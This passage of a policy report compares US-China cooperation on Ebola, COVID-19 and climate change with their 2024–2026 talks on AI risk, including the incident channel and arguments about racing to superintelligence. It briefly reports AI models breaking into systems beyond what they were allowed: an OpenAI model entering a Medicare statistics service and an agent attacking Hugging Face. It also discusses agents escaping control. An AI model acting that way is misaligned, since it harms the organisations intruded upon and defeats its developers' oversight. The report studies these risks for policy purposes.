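An outbreak in a third country makes cooperation easier because neither government has to open its own hospitals and laboratories to the other, but it doesn't give them a reason to cooperate. Americans and Chinese did no known joint work against Ebola in Congo in 2018 or 2026. An epidemic inside China doesn't rule cooperation out, since Beijing eventually worked closely with Americans on both SARS and HIV there. Bouey's *U.S.-China Collaboration on HIV/AIDS* traces the HIV work from 2002 to 2018.

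Location also affects who gets the blame. Neither Washington nor Beijing could accuse the other of starting Ebola, whereas the first known COVID-19 outbreak was in a Chinese city and both leaderships soon had to explain deaths at home. But blame does not always prevent cooperation. The two countries had blamed each other over climate change for decades before 2014, when they reached a deal by agreeing on wording that each could interpret in its own way. Other governments knew that the 2008 crisis had begun on Wall Street, but the United States paid for much of the rescue, and China was helping to save a system that had made it richer. Blame probably did more damage in 2020 because both leaderships needed someone else to blame for the deaths at home.

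### Power and self-interest

The cases also differed in how much relative power each country could have lost by cooperating. Sharing a laboratory in Sierra Leone gave away little. A joint vaccine programme in 2020 would have meant sharing valuable technology and the influence each country hoped to gain from its own vaccines. Climate cooperation also became harder once the two countries were competing over solar panels and electric cars. But neither country would have lost much power by working together in Congo in 2026, and they still did not attempt it.

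Even cooperation that requires little sacrifice can come to look like a strategic risk. The American and Chinese navies were still coordinating against Somali pirates when Jones wrote in 2021, but the US Navy was increasingly convinced that China was using the operations to prepare its fleet for a global role. American officials do not seem to have raised that objection to the Chinese army's Ebola mission in 2014.

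Matching domestic interests explain more of the successes. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, the January 2025 summary of a joint project with Brookings, finds that rivals have cooperated out of self-interest, not altruism. The United States and the Soviet Union each had an interest in fighting smallpox together. The Soviet Union was regularly importing cases from India and Pakistan, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. In 2014, Chinese leaders had reason to limit coal because of smog and to fight Ebola because Chinese companies were operating in West Africa.

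But self-interest explains parallel action better than joint action. A government that wants cleaner air, or to protect its mining companies in Congo, can act alone. The explanation is also hard to test, because anyone who knows that two states cooperated can usually find an interest they shared. Both countries had an enormous interest in ending COVID-19. As Haenle and Tcheyan pointed out, China needed its economy to recover before it could buy the American goods it had promised to buy in a January 2020 trade deal, and Trump needed those purchases to call the deal a success. By the spring, each leadership's interest in blaming the other had outweighed these shared interests.

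### Hostility, attention and working ties

Hostility between the US and China explains part of the record. Relations were calmer in 2014 than in 2020, and Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan. But hostility can't explain the lack of joint work on Ebola in 2026, when relations were friendly enough that the two countries' disease-control agencies could have shared a laboratory. By September, Washington had delayed announcing a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks in November. Some conflict remained, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting left disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved.

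Enemies have sometimes cooperated more. According to Jones, the American and Soviet governments arranged in 1956 for the American virologist Albert Sabin to work with Soviet colleagues on his new polio vaccine, which they then tested on millions of Soviet citizens. The two countries began working together against smallpox only a few years after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Leaders' attention matches the outcome in more of the cases. In 2014, Smith writes, Obama received daily briefings on Ebola and phoned other heads of state to ask for specific help. Rice convened the senior officials responsible at least weekly. Both presidents also backed the climate deal. By contrast, the White House disbanded its global health security team in May 2018, according to KFF, about three months before a large Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo. In 2026, neither Trump nor Xi made the new outbreak a priority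 in their dealings with each other.

CSIS gives fentanyl as another example. In October 2023 a bipartisan Senate delegation led by Chuck Schumer pressed Xi to stop the flow of chemicals used to make the drug. Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate a month later and reviewed progress when they met again in Peru in 2024. Officials in both countries therefore knew that their presidents would ask for results. American fentanyl overdose deaths fell during this period, though CSIS does not show how much of the fall was due to China.

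COVID-19 had both presidents' attention too. In early February 2020, Trump praised Xi after a phone call, and the same day Pompeo pledged up to $100 million to help China fight the virus. The next day, Haenle and Tcheyan report, Pompeo told American governors that competition with Beijing threatened their basic freedoms. Once the presidents started blaming each other, their attention made cooperation harder.

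Working ties between the two countries were strong before the Ebola epidemic of 2014, weaker before COVID-19 and weaker still by 2026. By then the US CDC also had less to offer a partner, because it had lost a quarter of its staff in a year, according to a doctor whom Busby cites. The decline in ties fits the record in all three outbreaks, but it is less clear that it caused the failure in 2020. Wright says in Majalla that the US embassy in Beijing kept its team of about 12 CDC officials working on infectious disease and pandemics. That is hard to reconcile with the CDC's figures, which show that its programme for detecting new outbreaks in China had lost all its American staff.

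Wright puts more weight on China's withdrawal. In 2019 the embassy invited several Chinese health officials to speak at an event marking 40 years of relations. All of them cancelled the day before, as tension over trade was rising. But American and Chinese scientists kept working together during the pandemic. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *How coronavirus scientists offer a formula for better US-China relations*, cites a study in which Chinese scientists collaborated on COVID-19 papers with Americans 2.7 times as often as with Britons, their next most common partners. This collaboration did not bring the two governments together.

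The Ebola epidemics of 2014 and 2026 are the most useful pair to compare. Both took place in Africa, neither government could blame the other for the virus, and joint work would have been cheap. In 2014 the presidents wanted to cooperate and their agencies had close ties, but in 2026 neither was true. The 2026 epidemic also differed because of fighting in eastern Congo, a stronger Africa CDC and the American exit from the WHO, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that presidential support and agency ties made the difference.

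### Do common threats and rivalry make each other worse?

Wright argues in Majalla that COVID-19 showed that common threats and great-power competition "exacerbate each other". Two officials told him that Trump had partly restrained advisers who wanted to contain China before the pandemic. Trump joined them by mid-March 2020, when lockdowns began to threaten his re-election. A third official said that Washington adopted more measures to contain China in the rest of that year than in the previous three years. Wright expects climate change to have a similar effect, as countries compete for raw materials and restrict trade with those that cut emissions too slowly.

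He also doubts that a friendlier American policy would have helped. European governments were much more willing than Trump to work with China in 2020, but China became more confrontational towards them too. The Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the major powers must choose between unrestrained confrontation and cooperation against existential threats.

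The comparison with Europe is good evidence for Wright, since China and the virus were the same and only the partner differed. Ebola in 2026 also supports him, because the thaw between Trump and Xi did not lead to joint work. But climate talks resumed in 2023 when Biden and Xi wanted calmer relations, so easing tension can at least restore cooperation that a quarrel has interrupted. The 2014 Ebola epidemic also showed that a common threat does not always worsen a rivalry. The Stimson Center's choice is too stark for the Cold War, when the superpowers fought proxy wars while working together against smallpox.

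### Can careful design keep cooperation apart from the quarrel?

According to the CSIS–Brookings project, governments can protect cooperation by designing it well. The project began in November 2022 and commissioned studies of smallpox, Cold War diplomacy, HIV and Ebola. In March 2024 it tried out the lessons at a four-day unofficial meeting on farming and climate in Bellagio, Italy. In the project's final brief, Ryan Hass, Ryan McElveen and Lily McElwee do not expect relations to improve and argue that waiting for them to do so "is not a strategy".

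The brief recommends that the presidents choose a few priorities and use summits as deadlines, and that governments treat cooperation on one problem as compatible with competition on others. It also recommends working through organisations that neither country controls, since each dislikes supporting programmes led by the other. During COVID-19, both gave substantial support to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, though they would not pool their own research. Unofficial experts can look for other opportunities to cooperate, provided they report what they learn to their governments.

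The project can't show which features made cooperation work, because it commissioned studies of cases in which rivals had cooperated, without failures to compare them with. It also tested a neutral location, in Bellagio, and described that test as "somewhat inconclusive". In 2026 both countries contributed to the African response to Ebola, which Africa CDC helps to lead, but neither reported working with the other. A neutral organisation can help rivals contribute to the same effort, but they may still do so separately.

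A CSIS brief acknowledges that some American analysts consider such cooperation a trap, fearing that Beijing would use Washington's wish for help to extract concessions elsewhere. The suspension of climate talks in 2022 supports this concern. The brief also finds little recent evidence of Beijing proposing joint projects, which suggests that Washington would usually be the one asking.

Jones had warned of this problem nine months before the suspension. He thought that handling each issue in its own "silo" could work, but feared that domestic politics or a downturn in relations would overwhelm the plan. When Kerry agreed a joint climate statement in China in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* complained that he had "kowtowed". Jones preferred to borrow from Cold War arms control, in which negotiators expected cheating and checked whether each side kept its promises. That approach depends less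 on goodwill, but it requires promises that outsiders can check. Jones noted that governments had not yet agreed on a credible way to verify their Paris Agreement commitments.

### How much five cases can prove

Because there are nine explanations and only five cases, several combinations of explanations fit the record equally well. The cases also overlap. The later climate record grew out of the 2014 deal, which Obama and Xi negotiated during the first Ebola epidemic.

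Comparing 2014 with 2020 cannot show which change made cooperation fail, because too much changed at once after 2017. The United States began a trade war and cut its health staff in China, while China gained expertise and tightened its control of data. American strategy also hardened. In documents quoted by CSIS, the White House welcomed a "stable, peaceful, and prosperous China" in 2015 but accused China in 2017 of trying to erode American security and prosperity.

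The change of president makes the comparison especially difficult, because Obama was in office for the two best cases and Trump for the two weakest. Biden's term helps a little, because it shows that a willing American president was not enough. He wanted climate cooperation and got some, but Beijing suspended it after Pelosi visited Taiwan. Xi led China throughout, so a change of Chinese leader cannot explain the differences, though his policies may have changed.

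The scores also depend on judgement. Someone who already knows cooperation went well in 2014 will notice Obama's phone calls and may give less weight to the calls between Trump and Xi in 2020.

With only five cases, it is safer to rule out explanations than to settle on one. A single clear exception is enough to show that a grave danger, friendly leaders or an outbreak in a third country does not guarantee joint work, but showing what does produce it would take many more cases. There is even less evidence about what leads either government to accept restraints that require sacrifice, because neither accepted any in these cases.

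## What have the two governments done about AI risk so far?

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024 and September 2026, and planned another round for November 2026. So far the two governments have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that the governments should set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

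The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had met near San Francisco. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares the meeting to "setting up the table". The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from technical ministries. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel on misuse and security, while Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had with climate talks.

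The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, but the Americans did not endorse this. Afterwards each government described the talks as constructive in its own summary, but they issued no joint statement and announced no project.

Six months later, when Biden and Xi met at the APEC summit in Lima, the White House announced that both had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Another newsletter, AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks for this statement. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the two presidents might have said the same thing without the talks.

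It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had jointly ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. But the promise required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It also did not rule out other uses of AI in the nuclear forces, such as sorting the warning data a human commander would act on. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by AI Safety China, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries agree on detailed limits and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

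### Twenty-eight months without formal talks

Officials did not formally discuss AI risk again until September 2026. According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about reviving the dialogue, and the two governments negotiated mainly over chips and computing power. Some Chinese experts kept asking for talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

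In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack into computer systems. It gave only selected organisations access, to help them secure their software. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "step function jump" and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited the same model as evidence that managing AI's risks had become a global problem. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

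People close to policy in both capitals were therefore alarmed by the same event just before their governments agreed to talk. This is some of the best evidence from AI for the weak version of the shared-threat claim, that fear leads rivals to talk. It is not conclusive, because Trump was about to visit Beijing and both governments wanted the visit to produce results, which gave them a reason to agree on something. Mythos may explain why AI was on the agenda. Bessent later named the planned AI talks as one of the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

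### The May summit in Beijing

Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews.

When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said that he and Xi had discussed them, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". He added that "we want to have some guardrails" and said repeatedly that the United States was far ahead. He objected that restraint is difficult in a race, but did not deny that AI could be dangerous. For the strong version of the claim to hold, shared danger would have to overcome that obstacle.

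Bessent described a narrower purpose, which was for the two countries to agree on good practice that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

### Why early reports of the September summit missed the agreement

The talks finally took place in September, during trade consultations in which Bessent led the American side shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges in those consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese state television reported that the commerce ministry called the AI talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first in the new series.

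The incident channel came out of these talks rather than the presidents' meeting. By 21 September, two days before Xi's visit began, Bessent had told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI security incidents, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a Phoenix Television report. He expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

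Early reports nevertheless said that the summit had produced no AI agreement. The timing explains much of the confusion. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared at about 11.30 p.m. on Friday 25 September, the last day of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Beijing did not comment immediately. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the agreement a few hours later. Journalists who wrote earlier on Friday had no published text from either government, although Bessent had already described the communication line on television.

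The two official texts, both of which appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
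| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the term probably doesn't change what the talks cover. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, and that the Chinese text did not use it. The early reports were partly right. The governments had agreed to talk and to set up a channel, but had not agreed on any rule for how anyone should build, test or use AI.

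### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

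Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Five days later, Gilad Abiri, in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next round of dialogue as planned for November, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate round. They may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the round, held one without announcing it, or delayed it.

The summit produced several statements about AI but no published agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the incident channel or a next round of AI talks.

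Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He was more open to guardrails than in September, when he had been reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on the same day that he spoke to NBC, he told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

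Bessent made a larger claim the next day. He said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, whereas in September each government had published the same basic agreement. Until Beijing confirms the military pledge, it is safer to treat it as the American account of what was said.

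### Which danger does each side mean?

American officials have described the danger of AI in different ways. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors. By September, he was also talking about AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July may well explain the change.

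In November Bessent added a third danger, cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was describing a threat from a rival and its products rather than a common one, and his remedy was more competition. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so Bessent's mention of runaway agents doesn't show that the American leadership as a whole fears them.

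Chinese leaders have been more consistent but vaguer. Xi's phrase about human control could refer to an AI system that escapes its developers, a weapon that fires without orders, or a company that the Party cannot supervise. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, is more specific. It proposes that the two countries agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and tell each other at once when a model escapes. Its author had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so it may reflect what Beijing wanted from the November round, but it is not an official position.

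Misuse by non-state actors looks like the easiest danger to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can attack power grids. But strict limits on access to open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably hurt Chinese companies more, because the best open models are Chinese. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted by AI Safety China, supports cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. However, she warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange. She also says China would not accept risk rules written by the United States alone.

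Loss of control is more clearly a shared danger, because a system that escaped in one country could do damage in the other. It is also harder to negotiate over, since to discuss it usefully each side would have to reveal something about how its strongest models behave and how well its laboratories contain them.

### What the incident channel still lacks

By mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel, which events would require a warning, or what the other side should do after receiving one. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the Chinese negotiators attributed this to a lack of time in September and said the two sides would take up specific issues in November. According to the commentary, they would have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

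Those details matter because an AI incident can look like an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank while its developers were testing it, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might not believe it was an accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that each side could mistake malfunctioning systems for deliberate attacks. Christopher LaRoche makes a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that Washington and Beijing still have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

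A government can also send a warning only if it knows what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but its government did not hear about the intrusion until September, Information Age reported in November. The agreement between Washington and Beijing could have helped only if OpenAI had told American officials promptly. In May Bessent said everything the leading companies were doing with the government on AI safety was voluntary.

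Even a government that knows about an incident may hesitate to report it. A quick warning that a model has escaped would help the other country protect itself, but it would also reveal what the model can do and how its developers lost control of it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could prevent even that.

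### Competition during the talks

The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them connected to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

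China has also moved to protect its technology. In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. American companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned abruptly before the Shenzhen summit over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy.

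None of this stopped the presidents from meeting, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the contacts can last. But these events also show how little the AI talks have changed the competition. Washington restricted chips in the same week its officials hoped to discuss safety. Bessent had said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and in November he called for American laboratories to keep their lead. He defended the military pledge by saying it had "nothing to do with competition". The nuclear statement and the incident channel also have little to do with competition, which may explain why the two governments could agree on them.

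### How deep does the cooperation go?

The American and Chinese governments have reached talk, one of the four depths of cooperation. Discussing testing methods, as Bessent hoped to do in November, would add useful technical content, but each country would still test its own models.

The two governments have taken some parallel action, each dealing with its own AI companies. Washington's arrangements in May were voluntary, and Bessent stressed that he did not want to stifle innovation. China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, before the Geneva meeting. Neither policy seems to depend on the dialogue, so they are weak evidence that shared fear has changed what either government does.

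The two governments have not announced any joint action, such as shared testing or a common team of investigators. Xiao has proposed joint exercises on AI-related risks as a narrow first step. The two sides would have to agree on a plausible accident and work out who would call whom, which would also help fill the gaps in the incident channel.

Neither country has accepted a restraint that requires a significant sacrifice. The nuclear promise comes closest, since it rules something out, but they gave up little by making it. Abiri points out that an incident channel becomes useful only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A binding requirement of that kind could delay a release and so reduce one country's lead. He says an idea that has already become American policy stands in the way.

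## How far does the climate and pandemic record apply to AI loss of control?

The United States and China have not yet had to choose between their competitive positions in AI and protection against losing control of it. Their record on climate change and pandemics is the best evidence of how they would choose, but it applies only where AI resembles those threats.

| | Climate change | Ebola, 2014–15 | COVID-19 | AI loss of control |
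|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger starts | In every country that burns fossil fuels | In West Africa | In China, as far as anyone knows | Most likely in an American or Chinese laboratory |
| Is the source of the danger also a prize? | Partly | No | No, though vaccines brought influence | Yes |
| Do governments know the threshold? | Roughly at best | They could count cases | They could count cases | No, and experts dispute the odds |
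| Who has to act | Most large economies | The affected states and a few donors | Every government | At the frontier, a few companies in two countries |
| Threat to leaders | Slow and indirect | Very small | To their health and their standing | Possibly to their hold on power |

### Who would get the blame

Of the climate and pandemic cases, COVID-19 most resembles AI loss of control in where the danger would begin. If an AI system escaped from an American or Chinese company, that country's government would be held responsible, and in 2020 both governments protected themselves by accusing each other.

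Accusations over AI have started early, after incidents that did little harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks later China's state broadcaster asked whether Washington should not "first investigate its own companies" before seeking limits on Chinese ones, according to the Center for American Progress. Each side also distrusts the other's models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database reported finding a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it.

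The US and China have one advantage with AI that they lacked with COVID-19. They can still agree on reporting rules before either has something to hide, because nobody yet knows whose laboratory will have the first serious accident. If each government thinks the other's companies are more reckless, each will expect to receive more warnings than it sends, which gives both a reason to agree. The rules would be hard to maintain once an accident had shown which government was wrong.

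Help can also come without an agreement. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent at Hugging Face. Zhang Yongzhen's coronavirus genome had also helped other countries without an agreement.

### When the danger is also the prize

Competition to build stronger AI systems creates the danger of losing control of them. By contrast, no government wanted the coronavirus to spread, and competition over clean technology reduced the danger from climate change, since a country that sold more solar panels also replaced more coal.

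Chatham House describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as both a prize and an existential risk "should the race be lost". The fear here is that the rival will win, which gives a government a reason to go faster. ABC News reports that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". The two-state game showed that a large enough prize can outweigh even a grave risk.

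The United States and China may not place equal value on being first to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. American Affairs finds that American developers largely agree that whoever does so first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage, while Chinese opinion is more divided. A government that doubts this advantage would expect to lose less by slowing down. But it may also doubt the danger of losing control of AI, because both the advantage and the danger depend on AI becoming that powerful.

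A pause would also favour whoever was ahead when it began. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who says American companies want others to slow down "while they keep running". Even if those companies stopped too, the pause would preserve their lead. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones. A gap this small makes a freeze less unequal, but it also lets each side hope to win.

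Few proposals openly include restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander quote one from Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements placing "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would prefer the two governments to share tools for narrow technical risks, which would not require either to weaken its position.

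### An unknown threshold

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, every group failed when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, even though the players knew the range and the odds. Governments don't know the range or the odds for AI, and nobody can say at what level of capability loss of control would become likely. AI is worse than climate change in this respect, because climate scientists can at least measure greenhouse gases and estimate the warming they cause.

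Better warning signs would reduce the uncertainty. In Shanghai and Beijing, Kelly and colleagues presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting signs of lost control before a crisis. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calling the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like. SARS alarmed Chinese officials in a similar way.

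An incident can also reassure people. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the July break-ins and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. A government could take this as proof either that the danger is real or that companies can manage it. Even a clear warning may come too late. In the newer experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players who learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought still mostly failed to reach it.

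### Few builders, many users

Climate diplomacy needed plans from almost every country, whereas a handful of companies in two countries build the strongest AI models. Barrett's theory suggests that such a small group can sustain an agreement more easily. But far more people use the models. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. Many of these models are open, so their makers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Washington and Beijing could together slow the development of new systems, but they could not control how everyone uses existing ones.

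In principle, leaders should be more willing to cooperate against a threat to their own power. The Center for American Progress expects the Chinese Communist Party to fear an AI system that could threaten its rule. But COVID-19 suggests that such fear can't be relied on to produce cooperation, because the pandemic threatened both leaderships' standing and they responded with accusations instead of joint work. Leaders who can survive a disaster by blaming another country have less reason to work with that country to prevent it. Loss of control might be different if leaders believed that blaming the other side wouldn't save them, but neither Trump nor Xi has said this.

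The US government has already briefly restrained its own AI companies. According to the Center for American Progress, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It did not restrict Chinese open models at the time. This suggests the United States can sometimes restrain its companies even if China does not do the same. But the limits delayed the companies by only weeks, and they applied to releasing models, not to training stronger ones.

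### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Optimists base their case on self-preservation. The article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this instinct may make cooperation possible where formal regulation fails. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, though it notes that the evidence is scattered.

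Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a stricter version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then work out what else those assumptions imply.

A rival that saw such a weapon coming would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. The builder could avoid this only if the rival was unaware of the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. If the rival was unaware, there would be no race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs vast data centres. And a rival that expected to win would have to be so close that the leader could not risk stopping for safety.

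The same assumptions raise the danger of losing control. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its maker. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a system that obeyed orders would let whoever commanded it overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman worry about American democracy, but the point applies equally to a Chinese leader deciding which general or company should control the system.

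They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, the kind of coordination problem Barrett thinks a treaty can solve. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0, so neither wants to race if it expects the other to hold back.

The conclusion depends heavily on that score of 2. A government that trusted its own safety methods might expect more than 10 from racing alone, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

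Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state does race. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, which means inspections would not have to be perfect. But a government that saw only a 1% risk in its own project would need to be almost certain that its rival was not building one. A government's confidence in its own engineers therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, whether or not that confidence is justified.

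A simpler reply is that a government can reject the idea of one decisive breakthrough and still compete as hard as it can for many smaller advantages. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence. But companies competing for customers could reach superintelligence without either government deciding to build it, and the argument about rational states would then be too late to prevent it.

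### Talk, but sign nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, welcomes talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits that only one side keeps. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan left the system in 1934, leaving the others with fleets planned around rules it no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapon programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI treaty would run into similar problems. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and an honest research programme looks the same as a dishonest one.

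Katzke and Futerman disagree with R Street about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked before. This describes a secret state project better than the AI industry of 2026, where the companies that train the strongest models also sell them to the public. R Street's position is more convincing here, although large data centres remain hard to hide.

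R Street's precedents are less apt. Japan's extra battleships endangered other countries, while a state that secretly built an AI system it could not control would also endanger itself. That risk gives a state some reason not to cheat, unless it believes its own system is safe. R Street also recommends crisis channels, so its advice is not an objection to the incident line. The advice protects the American position if loss of control is unlikely, but its main weakness is that it offers no way to slow down if loss of control is likely.

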